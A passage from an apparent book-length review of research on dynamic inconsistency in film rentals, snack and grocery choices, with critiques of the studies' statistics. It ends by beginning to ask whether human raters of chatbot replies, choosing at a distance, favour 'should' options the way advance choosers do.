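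Read and Loewenstein tested several good reasons people might have to plan for variety. Letting students taste all the snacks beforehand made no difference to the variety they chose, though it should have reduced it if they were hedging because they didn't know which snack they would like. Promising them a taste of everything straight afterwards, which removed any need to try new snacks for information, didn't reduce variety either. Reminding the students who chose week by week of their earlier choices also had no effect, though it should have increased variety if they wanted it but had forgotten what they had eaten.

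Read and Loewenstein conclude that the mistake is in the advance choices. When they asked the students who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer something else, 37 of 84 changed their minds at least once, and 31 of those 37 wanted less variety than they had chosen. One cause seems to be that people imagine a week as much shorter than it is, and so expect to be tired of their favourite snack when they won't be. Students who had chosen two snacks of one kind and one of another in advance put the odd one in the middle 65 percent of the time, as if to give themselves a rest, compared with 28 percent for students who chose week by week. The other cause is that people see a set of choices on one form as a package, and feel that a package should be varied.

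The students' changes of mind therefore ran mostly in one direction, which is the sign of dynamic inconsistency, but present bias did not cause them. A wish for variety may also have added to the shift towards highbrow films, but it is unlikely to have produced most of it. Suppose that on any evening 66 percent of people prefer a lowbrow film and 34 percent a highbrow one, regardless of delay. If everyone chose the other kind for the second film, the lowbrow share would drop to 34 percent, so about nine people in ten would have to switch to produce the observed 37 percent. But most people who wanted variety would then go back to their favourite kind for the third film, as the snack-eaters did, and the lowbrow share would climb back towards 66 percent. In fact it fell to 29 percent. This calculation assumes that the same people chose for all three evenings. If different people chose for each,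 a wish for variety could not have affected the shares at all.

In Khan and Dhar's experiments, students were more likely to take a lowbrow film when they knew they would choose again the following week. The people who chose one film at a time in the 1999 study may also have felt free to start with something light, if they knew more choices were coming. That would have widened the gap between the groups for a reason unrelated to delay.

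In their second experiment, Read and colleagues replaced the films with lottery tickets, some of them instant-win and others for a later prize draw. Again, people who chose several at once picked more tickets with the delayed reward, and a more varied set, than people who chose one at a time. This result helps with two of the doubts about the films. Choosing a prize-draw ticket doesn't make someone look more cultured, so participants had little reason to choose one to impress the researchers, and neither kind of ticket takes up a whole evening.

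### Scoring the Quickflix library

The Quickflix records cover what people did at home, with no researcher watching. Between March and June 2006, the 4,474 customers on the most popular plan rented 101,545 discs, about 23 each, and kept each disc for 12 days on average. Milkman and colleagues asked whether the same customer kept should films longer than want films, and whether she was more likely to watch two films in the reverse of the order she had ranked them if she had ranked the should film first.

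To measure how far each film was a should film or a want film, Milkman and colleagues used ratings from 145 American volunteers, who each rated 60 films on two scales from 1 to 7, one for how much of a should film it was and one for how much of a want film. They subtracted the want rating from the should rating to get a single score. Five hundred of the rated films were also in the Quickflix library. From these, they worked out how the score depended on genre, age, classification and other details the company recorded, and used the resulting formula to score all 17,258 titles. Being a documentary raised a film's score by nearly 2 points and being a drama by half a point, while being a comedy lowered it by 0.8 and being a horror film by 1. The highest score went to *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about the war in New Guinea, and the lowest to *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction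 horror film.

These scores are rough. Raters often disagreed about a film. Averaging over eight or nine of them removed much of the noise, but the formula explained only 44 percent of the variation in the averages. Each film also has the same score for every customer, so a war historian who is eager to see *Kokoda Frontline* counts as postponing a duty if she keeps it for a month. Errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller.

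Subtracting the want rating from the should rating creates another problem. Suppose one film gets 7 for should and 5 for want, and another gets 3 for both. The analysis treats the first as the should film of the pair because its score is higher (2 against 0). But the first film is better on both scales, so the pair involves no conflict between should and want. Such pairs can't have been rare, because the two ratings had only a weak negative correlation (−0.22).

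### Late returns and returns out of order

Customers kept a film about 2 percent longer for each standard deviation further towards should that it scored, or about six hours on the average of 12 days. This estimate compares films kept by the same customer and adjusts for each film's length, its place in the queue and the week Quickflix sent it. Its standard error is less than a tenth of its size. An extra hour of running time added less than 1 percent to the time a customer kept a film, so long running times do not explain the delay.

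To illustrate the effect, Milkman and colleagues calculate that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half (17 percent) longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. The difference looks large because the example is extreme. At 2 percent per standard deviation, the two films must be more than seven standard deviations apart, and few customers ever had such a pair at home.

The second analysis comes closer to measuring a change of mind. Milkman and colleagues took 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented consecutively, where she had ranked the first above the second and the second was sent to her before the first arrived back. She had said in advance which film she wanted sooner, and in principle could still reverse the order. Customers did so in 1,478 pairs, or 12 percent.

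| Film that the customer had ranked first | Pairs | Returned in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the higher should score | 6,019 | 13.3% |
| The one with the lower should score | 5,945 | 11.3% |

The difference of 2 points is unlikely to be due to chance. When Milkman and colleagues compared each customer with herself and allowed for length, the difference shrank to 1.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 2.7. Their other estimate uses how far apart the films' scores were instead of only which film scored higher. It shows an increase of 0.8 points per standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.3, so it is more clearly above zero.

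The effect is systematic but small. Out of 100 pairs in which the customer had put the should film first, about 87 were returned in the planned order. Of the 13 that were not, 11 or 12 would probably have been reversed anyway, because customers reversed pairs with the want film first almost as often. The contrast between should and want therefore explains only a small part of why people depart from their film plans.

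The results for individual customers are also modest. Milkman and colleagues could estimate a separate effect for 3,915 customers, and 55 percent of them kept should films longer than want films. Random variation would put about half of the customers in that group even if nobody were present-biased, so this percentage doesn't indicate how many customers are present-biased, although Milkman and colleagues present it that way.

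### Why the effect is so much smaller than in the experiment

In the experiment, the lowbrow share was 29 percentage points higher when people chose for tonight than when they chose for a week later. At Quickflix, the comparable difference was 1 or 2 points. Part of the gap comes from the data, which record when discs came back but not when anyone watched them. Milkman and colleagues therefore had to infer the viewing order from the return order. Some customers must have finished the first film before the second arrived, so they could not have watched the two in the opposite order. Milkman and colleagues assumed that every disc spent one day in the post, which is almost certainly too short. When they assumed a longer time, which excludes more of these cases, the estimate rose. They kept the one-day assumption because a longer one, if wrong, could inflate the estimate.

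Some changes of mind also don't show up in return dates. A customer who gives up on a documentary and posts it back unwatched leaves the same record as one who watched it on schedule. A commenter on Farrell's post said that he and his wife usually rented one film of each kind from a video shop, always watched the lighter one first, and often returned the other unwatched.

The choices also differed. Read and colleagues picked titles that were clearly either should or want films, whereas the films in most Quickflix pairs were much closer together. A person in the experiment who took a comedy for tonight gave up the highbrow film for that occasion, but a Quickflix customer who watched the action film on Saturday could watch the documentary on Sunday. Quickflix customers had also put every film in the queue themselves, so someone who had learned that she never got round to documentaries could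 stop ordering them, and she would then disappear from the comparison.

Customers may also have chosen films only shortly before watching them. A typical exchange took two days, and customers could rearrange their queues whenever they liked, so someone could decide on Thursday evening what to watch on Saturday, which is barely an advance choice. Another of Farrell's commenters pointed out that subscribers to Netflix, the American equivalent, could put a lowbrow film at the top of the list just before the next disc went out.

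The 1 or 2 points therefore probably underestimate how often people abandon a worthy film for an amusing one. But they are a better guide than the experiment to how much this changes the order in which people watch films they have picked for themselves.

### Keeping a film for the right mood

Even if the difference between should and want films is real, it may not come from present bias. Customers may have liked the should films more and kept them to watch again or lend to friends. Milkman and colleagues reply that films with high should scores were slightly less popular, and that the effect on holding times grew by more than 30 percent when they looked only at the 200 most popular titles. How often people rent a film is a poor measure of how much they enjoy it, but the researchers also had subscribers' average rating of each film, and these ratings had no detectable relation to how long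 customers kept the films.

A more plausible rival explanation is that people are rarely in the mood for a documentary but value it highly when they are. Suppose the subscriber is in that mood one evening in ten, when the documentary is worth 12 to her. On the other nine evenings it is worth 3, while the action film is worth 5 on any evening. She should watch the action film on most evenings, but she might still have been right to order the documentary first, so that she would have it at home when the mood came. A person with no present bias would make the same choices. Strack and Taubinsky's snack example works in the same way.

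Milkman and colleagues try to rule this out by looking at customers' experience. If keeping documentaries for weeks were sensible, they argue, customers would have no reason to stop doing it. Yet the more discs a customer had rented since January, the smaller the difference in how long they kept should and want films. Customers with average experience kept a should film 2.1 percent longer per standard deviation. The figure was 1.3 percent for customers one standard deviation above average in experience, and 2.9 percent for those one below. Experienced customers did not manage this by ordering fewer should films, and Milkman and colleagues infer that they had learned to control their present bias. One subscriber among Farrell's commenters described such a strategy. She arranged her queue so that she never had more than one "virtue" film at home.

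The inference is weaker than it looks because these figures mix changes within a customer with differences between customers. People who rent a lot may be keener on films and have less trouble with documentaries from the start. People who let worthy films pile up may also cancel. Two of Farrell's commenters had left Netflix for this reason, and if Quickflix lost customers this way, those who stayed would show a smaller effect even if nobody had learned anything.

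Milkman and colleagues do report a test that avoids this problem. They looked separately at each of 1,900 customers who had rented more than 20 discs, and found that the effect shrank with experience for 51.4 percent of them. They describe this as significantly more than half, but it isn't, because a result at least this far from 50 percent would occur about one time in five if every customer had an even chance of going either way. The reported test seems to compare 51.4 percent with 48.6 percent, the share of customers who went the other way, instead of with 50. The data on returns out of order also point towards learning, but not significantly. The newest customers changed fastest, which fits with learning, but new customers may also be the most likely to quit.

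Even if customers did learn, they may not have learned self-control. A new subscriber who waits until she is in the right mood for a documentary still has to find out how often that mood comes and which documentaries suit it. As she gets better at this, she will keep the discs for less time.

The other evidence is a survey of 121 people who had rented a should film before a want film but returned the want film first. Asked to pick one of three reasons, 64.5 percent said the want film was more appealing when the time came to choose, 31.4 percent said they were keeping the should film until they were in the mood for it, and 4.1 percent said they had liked the should film so much that they held on to it. The last figure is good evidence against the idea that people keep should films because they love them. The other two are harder to interpret. Milkman and colleagues count the first answer as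 procrastination, but a tired person with no present bias would also find the want film more appealing at that moment. The researchers also note that some of the 31.4 percent may have been present-biased people who wrongly expected the mood to arrive.

Planned variety could also contribute, though Milkman and colleagues do not test for it. A queue is a set of choices made together, like the students' order of snacks. A subscriber who mainly enjoys action films might add a few documentaries for variety, then find on Saturday that she wants less variety than she planned.

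Quickflix set no due dates. Letting customers ask for one would help to tell these explanations apart. A deadline can only get in the way of a customer who is sensibly waiting for the right mood, so if customers asked for one, it would be hard to explain their request by moods alone.

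## Food chosen for next week and for now

A Quickflix customer who puts off a documentary may be giving in to temptation or waiting for an evening that suits it. Food allows a cleaner test, because researchers can offer the same person the same foods twice, a week apart. One experiment did this with snacks in Amsterdam, and another with groceries in Chicago and Los Angeles. In both, people moved towards want options on the day, but the shift was large when they chose one snack and very small when they chose ten grocery items.

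### One snack, chosen twice

Read and van Leeuwen tested their prediction on 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. They approached people at work, said they were giving away free snacks, and asked each person which snack to bring them in a week. People could choose apples, bananas, two kinds of chocolate bar, crisps or a Dutch nut snack. In a separate test, people from the same population had ranked the two fruits as the healthiest.

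A week later the researchers came back and asked each person what they wanted right away, without mentioning the first choice. None of the participants knew that this was an experiment. Many felt they should take the snack they had ordered, so the researchers told them they could have anything and showed them a list with only names on it as proof that nobody had recorded their orders.

In advance, 99 of the 200 chose fruit, but on the day about 34 did, or 17 percent. About 70 of the 99 who had ordered fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Passing whims would have produced roughly equal numbers of switches in each direction.

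The researchers also varied the time of day. Some people chose just after lunch, when most would be full, and others in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. This produced four groups of 50. (Read and van Leeuwen give the switches as percentages, so the last column is rounded to whole people.)

| Ordered | Received | Chose fruit in advance | Chose fruit on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late afternoon | Late afternoon | 11 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
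| After lunch | Late afternoon | 23 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Late afternoon | After lunch | 28 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| After lunch | After lunch | 37 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

Across all 200 people in this experiment, 50 percent chose fruit for next week and 83 percent chose an unhealthy snack for today. The figures people often quote, 74 percent and 70 percent, are right only for the last row, the 50 people who chose after lunch both times. Quoting them for the whole experiment makes people's plans look healthier than they were and puts the drop in fruit at 44 points instead of 33.

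### Separating delay from hunger

Two of the groups chose at the same time of day on both occasions, so they should have been about equally hungry each time. The number choosing fruit still fell in both groups, from 37 to 15 among those who were full both times and from 11 to 4 among those who were hungry both times. Nine of the 11 hungry people who had first ordered fruit switched, and the drop in that group is smaller only because so few had ordered fruit to begin with.

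The people who ordered when hungry and received their snack after lunch provide an even better test. Their fruit choices fell from 28 in advance to 9 on the day, when they should have risen if hunger alone decided what people chose.

Hunger affected the advance choices in two ways. First, people allowed for how hungry they would be. Of the 100 who expected their snack after lunch, 65 ordered fruit, compared with 34 of the 100 who expected it in the late afternoon. Second, they were influenced by how hungry they were when ordering, although this had no bearing on what they would want in a week. Of the 100 who ordered after lunch, 60 chose fruit, compared with 39 of the 100 who ordered in the late afternoon. Loewenstein's theory of visceral factors predicts this second effect, but the β–δ model does not account for it.

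However, a failure to imagine future hunger can't explain the main result. The people who were hungry both times were already hungry when they ordered, so they knew how hunger felt, yet most of those who had ordered fruit still switched to something else. They demanded self-control of themselves for next week but not for now, and Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

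Two smaller findings are less secure. Men and women ordered similar snacks in advance, but on the day women took significantly more unhealthy ones than men did. Read and van Leeuwen had predicted this from a survey in which more women than men saw sweet foods as pleasant but unhealthy. They also suggest that planning to eat well helps people do so, because the groups that had ordered more fruit took more of it on the day. Among people who received their snack at the same time of day, fruit was taken by 21 of the 100 who had ordered after lunch and 13 of the 100 who had ordered in the late afternoon, a gap that would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

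People might still have switched because they learned something during the week. In the published version of their paper, Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can address this objection when people can put a price on their preferences. In their snack example, new information leads many people to switch, but the average value of the unhealthy snack stays the same because gains for some people offset losses for others. If Read and van Leeuwen had asked how much people would pay to swap an apple for a Mars bar, a rise in the average price between the two visits would have been much stronger evidence of dynamic inconsistency than the switches alone.

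### Minutes, hours and days ahead

In the β–δ model, delay matters only if it turns an immediate choice into one for later, so the model's predictions depend heavily on how long "now" lasts. Experiments on lunch suggest that it may last no more than a couple of hours.

VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein, in *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?*, gave a free lunch to 195 students whose classes ended around midday. Half, picked at random, ordered before class. The others ordered as they came out, between 80 and 170 minutes later, and received their food immediately. Lunches ordered before class averaged 890 calories, compared with 999 for those ordered afterwards. The sandwiches were almost the same in both groups. Most of the difference came from the drinks and the choice between a cookie and fruit.

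The students who ordered early didn't seem to make up for it later. They left about as much of their lunch uneaten as the others did, and fewer of them planned an afternoon snack (44 percent versus 65 percent).

They were also less hungry when they ordered, by 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. VanEpps and colleagues estimate that hunger accounted for about 25 of the roughly 100 calories, but this estimate is not statistically significant, and they favour present bias as the explanation. The 95 percent confidence interval for hunger's contribution runs from a reduction of 70 calories to an increase of 14, so hunger could account for most of the effect. The Amsterdam experiment is better evidence that delay itself matters.

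The effect was smaller when nobody could eat right away. At the offices of Humana, an American health-care company, VanEpps and colleagues had employees order lunch online before 10 a.m. in some weeks and after 11 a.m. in others. The kitchen needed half an hour, so even late orders involved an average wait of 42 minutes, compared with 168 for early ones. Early lunches averaged 568 calories and late ones 598. If timing had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. That figure overstates the evidence because the researchers checked the data before deciding to collect more, which makes a chance finding more likely. They found no significant effect in a first group of employees, then recruited a second group, added labels to the low-calorie meals and pooled the results. Employees could also skip ordering on any day, so the early and late lunches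 may not have come from the same mix of people.

In earlier data from the same company, each extra hour between ordering lunch and collecting it was associated with about 38 fewer calories. These employees chose when to order, and those who wanted a light lunch may have ordered early for that reason.

Early ordering cut calories by about 11 percent among the students and 5 percent among the employees. We would expect this gap if "now" covers only a short time, since only the students who ordered late were choosing food to eat immediately. But the two estimates are close enough that the difference could be chance, and the menus and the people also differed. When VanEpps and colleagues asked the employees, 87 percent thought the time of ordering made no difference to how healthily they chose. That may show naivety, but if the true effect is 30 calories, their belief was nearly correct.

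Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010), in *I’ll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, studied longer delays. They analysed more than a million orders that customers of a North American online grocer had placed between one and five days before delivery. They compared each customer's orders with one another, using a should-minus-want score like the one they had used for films. Biscuits and ice cream scored near the bottom, and fruit, vegetables and toothpaste near the top.

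Among orders placed two to five days ahead, spending shifted slightly towards should items as the delay grew. Each extra day raised the share spent on fresh food by 0.24 percentage points, or 37 cents on an average order of $155, and reduced the share spent on treats by 0.04 points, or 7 cents. A customer who ordered five days ahead instead of two would therefore spend about $1.10 more on fresh food. Next-day orders, which made up three-quarters of the total, didn't fit this pattern. They contained about the same mix as orders placed two days ahead.

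Milkman and colleagues had expected next-day orders to contain the most want items. To explain why they didn't, they surveyed 230 people and found that those who imagined shopping for tomorrow listed more food for particular meals. People also tended to class such food as should items. This explanation may be right, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the result.

The β–δ model offers a simpler explanation of the grocery orders. Under this model, the length of the delay should have made no difference, because no customer could get her groceries before the next day and so none of the choices was immediate. The records come close to this pattern. They fit hyperbolic discounting less well, since under that model the extra weight on the near future should have faded fastest between the first day and the second. The small trend from two to five days may have nothing to do with self-control.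 Customers chose how far ahead to order, and as Milkman and colleagues acknowledge, whatever leads people to plan ahead may also lead them to buy healthier food.

### Ten foods and a surprise at the door

The most thorough study of food chosen in advance is *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020). Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger worked with a small grocery store in Chicago and a large one in Los Angeles, both in poor neighbourhoods with few supermarkets. The stores offered customers free home delivery for a few weeks, and 389 people took part without being told it was an experiment.

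Each shopper filled a basket with ten one-dollar items from a list of twenty foods, half of them fruits or vegetables and half sweets or salty snacks. About a week later, a delivery person brought the basket and some extra food, and offered the shopper up to four exchanges. In Chicago the extras were four foods picked to suit that shopper's tastes, and in Los Angeles they were all twenty from the list. Shoppers had not known about the exchanges in advance. They could have ordered any of these foods the week before, so an exchange meant reversing an earlier choice.

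At the first delivery, 38 percent of shoppers exchanged something. Half of the shoppers in Los Angeles had a second delivery on the same terms, and when those deliveries are included, 46 percent of all shoppers made at least one exchange. Among the 85 people who had a second delivery, the share making an exchange rose from 40 percent the first time to 67 percent the second. The second deliveries are harder to interpret because some shoppers, having seen the extra food once, may have expected it again and taken less care over their orders.

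Shoppers made exchanges in 203 of 474 baskets. In 91 of these, the balance between fruit or vegetables and snacks stayed the same, for example when a shopper swapped one fruit for another. In 96 the basket ended up with less fruit and vegetables, and in 16 with more. The shift was clearly away from fruit and vegetables, but the average basket lost only 0.19 of its roughly six fruit or vegetable items and gained 59 calories, or about 2 percent.

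The contrast with Amsterdam comes partly from what each study counts. In Amsterdam, 35 percent of people switched from a healthy snack to an unhealthy one, while in this study 20 percent of baskets became less healthy. The studies differ more in how much people changed when they changed their minds. An office worker who took the Mars bar gave up the apple entirely, while a shopper typically swapped only one of her ten items. She had probably ordered some snacks among the ten already and so had less reason to want another.

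The shoppers also had to give back something they had ordered, whereas the researchers in Amsterdam asked people to choose again. The groceries were not meant to be eaten as soon as they arrived, although the shoppers in Los Angeles said they ate about 85 percent of the food within three days.

Sadoff and colleagues consider several other explanations for the exchanges. In Chicago all the fruits and vegetables were perishable and none of the snacks were, so shoppers may have rejected bruised produce. But in Los Angeles most of the food in both categories was perishable, and the results were similar. Shoppers there who had become very hungry since placing their orders were no more likely to make an exchange, nor were those with more children present. These two checks are limited because they count every exchange, including the many that swapped one fruit for another. Hunger might still have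 influenced whether people switched to healthier or less healthy food.

It is unclear whether the results would hold for richer shoppers. Cheung (2020) finds strong present bias for both food and money among 697 low-income Chinese high school students, and suggests that some careful studies find none for money because their participants are better off. But most of the low-income American shoppers in Brownback and colleagues' study showed no present bias for money, which counts against this explanation.

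### Who gave up the chance to exchange

Before a later delivery, Sadoff and colleagues asked shoppers whether they wanted the option to make exchanges again or would rather stick to their orders. Just over half (53 percent) chose to stick to them, which the researchers count as commitment. The people who seemed to need it most were the least likely to take it. Sixty percent of those who had never exchanged anything chose commitment, compared with 44 percent of those who had. The gap appeared in both cities:

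| After the first delivery | Consistent shoppers choosing commitment | Inconsistent shoppers choosing commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 55 of 136 (40%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |
| Los Angeles | 95 of 105 (90%) | 39 of 66 (59%) |

Sadoff and colleagues infer that the people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. If so, voluntary commitment will mostly attract people who don't need it. Earlier studies of saving and work found a weak relationship in the opposite direction.

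A shopper who looked at the extra food last time and wanted none of it may decline it this time simply because she has no use for it, rather than to commit herself to her order. In Chicago, the caller encouraged this by asking whether the shopper would like extra items brought along. Some people may also have said no to save the delivery person trouble. In Los Angeles, the researchers changed the wording to make clear that either answer was fine and that declining meant sticking to the order, but a shopper who expected to make no exchanges still had nothing to lose by declining. Keeping the option doesn't prove naivety either, just as refusing commitment didn't prove it among Danzer and Zeidler's students.

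A better test would charge people for commitment, because someone who merely had no use for the extra food would not pay to have it left behind.

Sadoff and colleagues also tried to measure the offer's effect, using the baskets from before it was made. They calculated that if everyone who later chose commitment had been held to their original orders, the baskets would have contained only about 1 percent more fruit and vegetables, because most people who committed had not been making exchanges anyway.

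Sadoff and colleagues conclude that offering commitment does little. But in Los Angeles they also chose at random who would get the offer for the second delivery, and the differences were larger in this more direct test. Baskets in the group with the offer had 9 percent fewer calories (standard error 3.5) and 6 percent more fruit and vegetables (standard error 4.3). The researchers attribute this to an unusually high number of exchanges in the group without the offer. With about 85 people in each group, the effect could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

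### Working back from baskets to preferences

The number of exchanges shows how often people changed their minds, but not how much they valued different foods. To estimate those values, Sadoff and colleagues used a rank-ordered logit, a model that uses people's choices to infer how much they value features of the options.

In this model a food's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight, plus a random element. The features are whether it is a fruit or vegetable, how much fat, carbohydrate and protein it contains and, in Los Angeles, whether it is perishable. If *v*ⱼ is the part of food *j*'s value that comes from its features, the probability that a shopper prefers it to everything else in a set of foods is

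$$P(j \text{ first}) = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_k e^{v_k}},$$

where the sum runs over all the foods in the set. With only two foods, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For a longer ranking, the model applies the formula repeatedly, first to all twenty foods, then to the nineteen that remain, and so on. A basket doesn't reveal a full ranking. It shows only that the shopper preferred the foods she chose to the foods she left out, so the method allows for every order within each of those two groups.

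Suppose a shopper chooses two foods from two fruits and two snacks, and only whether a food is a fruit affects her choice. If being a fruit has a weight of zero, she is equally likely to choose any pair, so she takes both fruits one time in six. If the weight is 0.69, each fruit counts twice as much as each snack in the formula. Her first pick is then a fruit with probability 4/6 and her second with probability 2/4, so she takes both fruits one time in three. The researchers estimate the weights by finding the ones that make the actual baskets most probable.

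They did this separately for advance and immediate choices. Across both cities, the weight on being a fruit or vegetable was 0.229 in advance choices and 0.179 in immediate ones, a fall they describe as about 25 percent. Among shoppers who made exchanges, it fell by about half, from 0.217 to 0.100. The fall had to be larger in this group, because shoppers who exchanged nothing had the same basket both times, and including them reduces the average change.

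These percentages look larger than the changes in choice they imply. For a fruit and a snack with the same fat, carbohydrate and protein, the model with the weights for all shoppers predicts that people would prefer the fruit 55.7 percent of the time in advance and 54.5 percent at the door. With the weights for those who made exchanges, the figures are 55.4 and 52.5 percent.

The average also combines two cities with very different results. In Los Angeles the weight fell from about 0.51 to 0.45, or 12 percent. In Chicago it fell from 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, to −0.03. The estimated falls of 0.06 and 0.07 are similar, and both are clearly larger than chance would produce, so the direction is more reliable than any single percentage. The test rules out random shocks that are equally likely to favour any food, but not the lopsided learning in Strack and Taubinsky's example.

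In Los Angeles the researchers also asked shoppers how much they liked eating each food and how often they felt they should eat it. When they fitted the model to these ratings, fruit and vegetables had a weight of 1.71 for "should" and 0.97 for "want". Advance choices likewise gave fruit and vegetables more weight than immediate choices did. The estimated gap between "should" and "want" was 48 percent for inconsistent shoppers and 39 percent for consistent ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sadoff and colleagues write the opposite, that the gap was proportionally smaller among inconsistent shoppers, and take this as further evidence that such people are less aware of the conflict.

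### Whether the exchanges made shoppers worse off

If a shopper orders carrots but swaps them for crisps at the door, the swap is a loss judged by her advance choice and a gain judged by her immediate one. Sadoff and colleagues calculated the effect both ways. They also tried a third measure using only unambiguous choices, the foods that the shopper took both times or left out both times.

The third measure builds on the work of the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who proposed judging people's welfare only by choices that don't conflict. Suppose a shopper choosing among apples, biscuits, carrots and crisps orders apples and carrots, then exchanges the carrots for crisps. She chose apples both times and rejected biscuits both times, so apples are better for her than biscuits. Bernheim and Rangel would leave carrots and crisps unranked. Sadoff and colleagues use the unambiguous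 choices to estimate how much she values each feature of a food, then apply those weights to the foods she exchanged. If she consistently takes fruit and vegetables over snacks, the model implies that the carrots were better for her than the crisps. This method always produces an answer, but it assumes that she values carrots for the same reasons as apples.

For each of the 203 baskets with an exchange, the researchers estimated all three sets of weights and compared the basket as ordered with the basket as kept. The advance and immediate measures gave opposite results for 68 baskets, a third of the total. In 67 of these, as one would expect, the advance measure showed a loss and the immediate measure a gain.

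In the other 135 cases the two measures agreed, counting the exchange as a loss 69 times and as a gain 66 times. The measure based on advance choices can count abandoning one of them as a gain because its weights come from the whole basket. If a shopper orders nine snacks and one bag of carrots, the weights favour snacks and the model treats the carrots as a random error, so exchanging them for crisps counts as a gain.

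The unambiguous measure sided with the other two whenever they agreed. Where they disagreed, it sided with each about half the time.

These individual results are all rough, because the model estimates four weights for each shopper from a single division of twenty foods into those she took and those she left. Sadoff and colleagues also report that the typical exchange lowered the basket's value by about 4 percent on the advance measure and raised it by about 5 percent on the immediate measure. These percentages have no firm meaning, because adding the same amount to every food's value would change them but leave the predictions unchanged, as with Bradley–Terry scores. In 29 of the 203 cases, the basket the shopper had ordered even had a negative estimated value. Adding the same amount to every food wouldn't change whether an exchange raised or lowered the basket's value, because both baskets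 contain ten items and the added amounts cancel.

A second method gives a more meaningful estimate of size by assuming that each shopper has an ideal share of fruit and vegetables and is slightly worse off when she departs from it. Someone who would ideally have six fruits or vegetables out of ten items, but ends up with five, is as well off as if she had 9.8 items in her ideal mix instead of 10. The median loss among shoppers who made exchanges was also 0.2 items, whether the researchers treated the advance or the immediate choice as the ideal.

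Sadoff and colleagues then used the three measures to compare policies. One was the offer of commitment. Another would force everyone to keep what she had ordered. The third would do so only where the unambiguous measure counted the exchanges as a loss. The table shows how many of the 474 baskets would have left the shopper better or worse off than free exchange did:

| Policy | Advance measure | Immediate measure | Unambiguous measure |
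|---|---|---|---|
| Offer commitment | 59 better, 28 worse | 34 better, 53 worse | 46 better, 41 worse |
| Make everyone keep her order | 136 better, 67 worse | 70 better, 133 worse | 102 better, 101 worse |
| Make only some keep their orders | 101 better, 1 worse | 69 better, 33 worse | 102 better, 0 worse |

Forcing everyone to keep their order would have made the outcome worse for 14 percent of baskets by the advance measure and for 28 percent by the immediate measure. If the estimates are right, the rule would have done harm in about one basket in seven even by the standard of someone who thinks advance choices should always prevail. It would also have increased the fruit and vegetables in the average basket by about 3 percent.

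The selective policy looks much better. It helps more often than it harms by every measure, and Sadoff and colleagues suggest that it deserves further study. Part of this success comes from how the researchers picked the baskets. They picked them after seeing which exchanges people had made, and chose exactly those where the unambiguous measure showed a loss, so that measure could not have found any harm. The other two measures rest largely on the same choices, so they are likely to agree.

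A real grocer would have to decide before the delivery whose orders to make final, and what each shopper had done in the past would be a weak guide. Among the 85 people with two deliveries on the same terms, the correlation between making an exchange at the first and at the second was only 0.20, and more than half of those who kept their first order unchanged went on to change the second.

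## Whether rating AI outputs resembles choosing for later

A shopper who orders carrots a week ahead will eat them herself. Someone paid to compare chatbot replies also makes choices that take effect later, but on other people. If her judgements nevertheless resemble the shopper's order, the film and food studies suggest that chatbots trained on them will lean towards should options. The argument has three premises:

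1. Raters compare replies at a distance from any use of them.
2. Distance moves choices towards should options.
3. The replies that raters compare differ as should and want options do, with one better now and the other better later.

Together, these points imply that raters pick the "should" reply more often than people do when they need a reply themselves, and that a reward model fitted to the ratings therefore scores it higher.

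A student has an algebra exercise due on Wednesday morning, and a chatbot can give her a hint or the full answer. The full answer gets her to bed sooner, while the hint prepares her better for the exam. Suppose the full answer is worth 6 units more to her that night, the hint is worth 10 units more later, and her β is 0.5. On Sunday, when she decides how the chatbot should behave that week, both benefits are still in the future, so β scales them down equally and she prefers hints. At midnight on Tuesday, she compares 6 with 0.5 × 10 = 5 and asks for the full answer. The argument assumes that a paid rater who sees the same two replies will choose as the student does on Sunday.

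### Four kinds of distance

The film and food studies varied only the delay between choosing and receiving. A paid rater also judges for someone else, may be judging a hypothetical case, and has no stake in the outcome.

| | Student on Sunday | Student at midnight | Paid rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before using the reply | Two days | None | She never uses it |
| Whose homework it is | Her own | Her own | A stranger's |
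| Whether the exercise is real | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Who lives with the result | She does | She does | Someone else |

Delay is the best-supported kind of distance, but it applies least clearly to the rater. Developers collect comparisons before anyone uses the trained system, and Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to methods in which the system doesn't stop to wait for human feedback. In the β–δ model, however, the relevant delay is the chooser's wait for her own benefits, and the rater has none to wait for. The request she reads also comes from somebody who wants help now. If she puts herself in the student's place, she may imagine Tuesday at midnight and favour the full answer for the same reason the student does.

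People's judgments may differ from their actions. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often don't behave as they would want a machine to, which is one argument for asking them to compare outputs instead of having the machine imitate them. A student who copies answers may still think that a good tutor would give hints. But she can think so even while she is copying, so her opinion doesn't depend on choosing in advance.

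### Choosing for someone else

People choosing for others often pick the more enjoyable option. Lu, Liu and Fang (2016), in *Hedonic products for you, utilitarian products for me*, gave 75 undergraduates 11 imaginary choices between something practical and something pleasurable. Those choosing for themselves took the pleasurable option 48 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those choosing for a friend. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 27 percentage points.

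Some of the pairs, such as a printer and a stereo, involve no conflict between now and later. Three are closer to the choices in this subject:

| Pleasurable option, and the alternative | Chosen for oneself | Chosen for a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy, not documentary | 69% | 86% |
| Cake, not fruit | 26% | 39% |
| Entertaining reading, not science reading | 36% | 69% |

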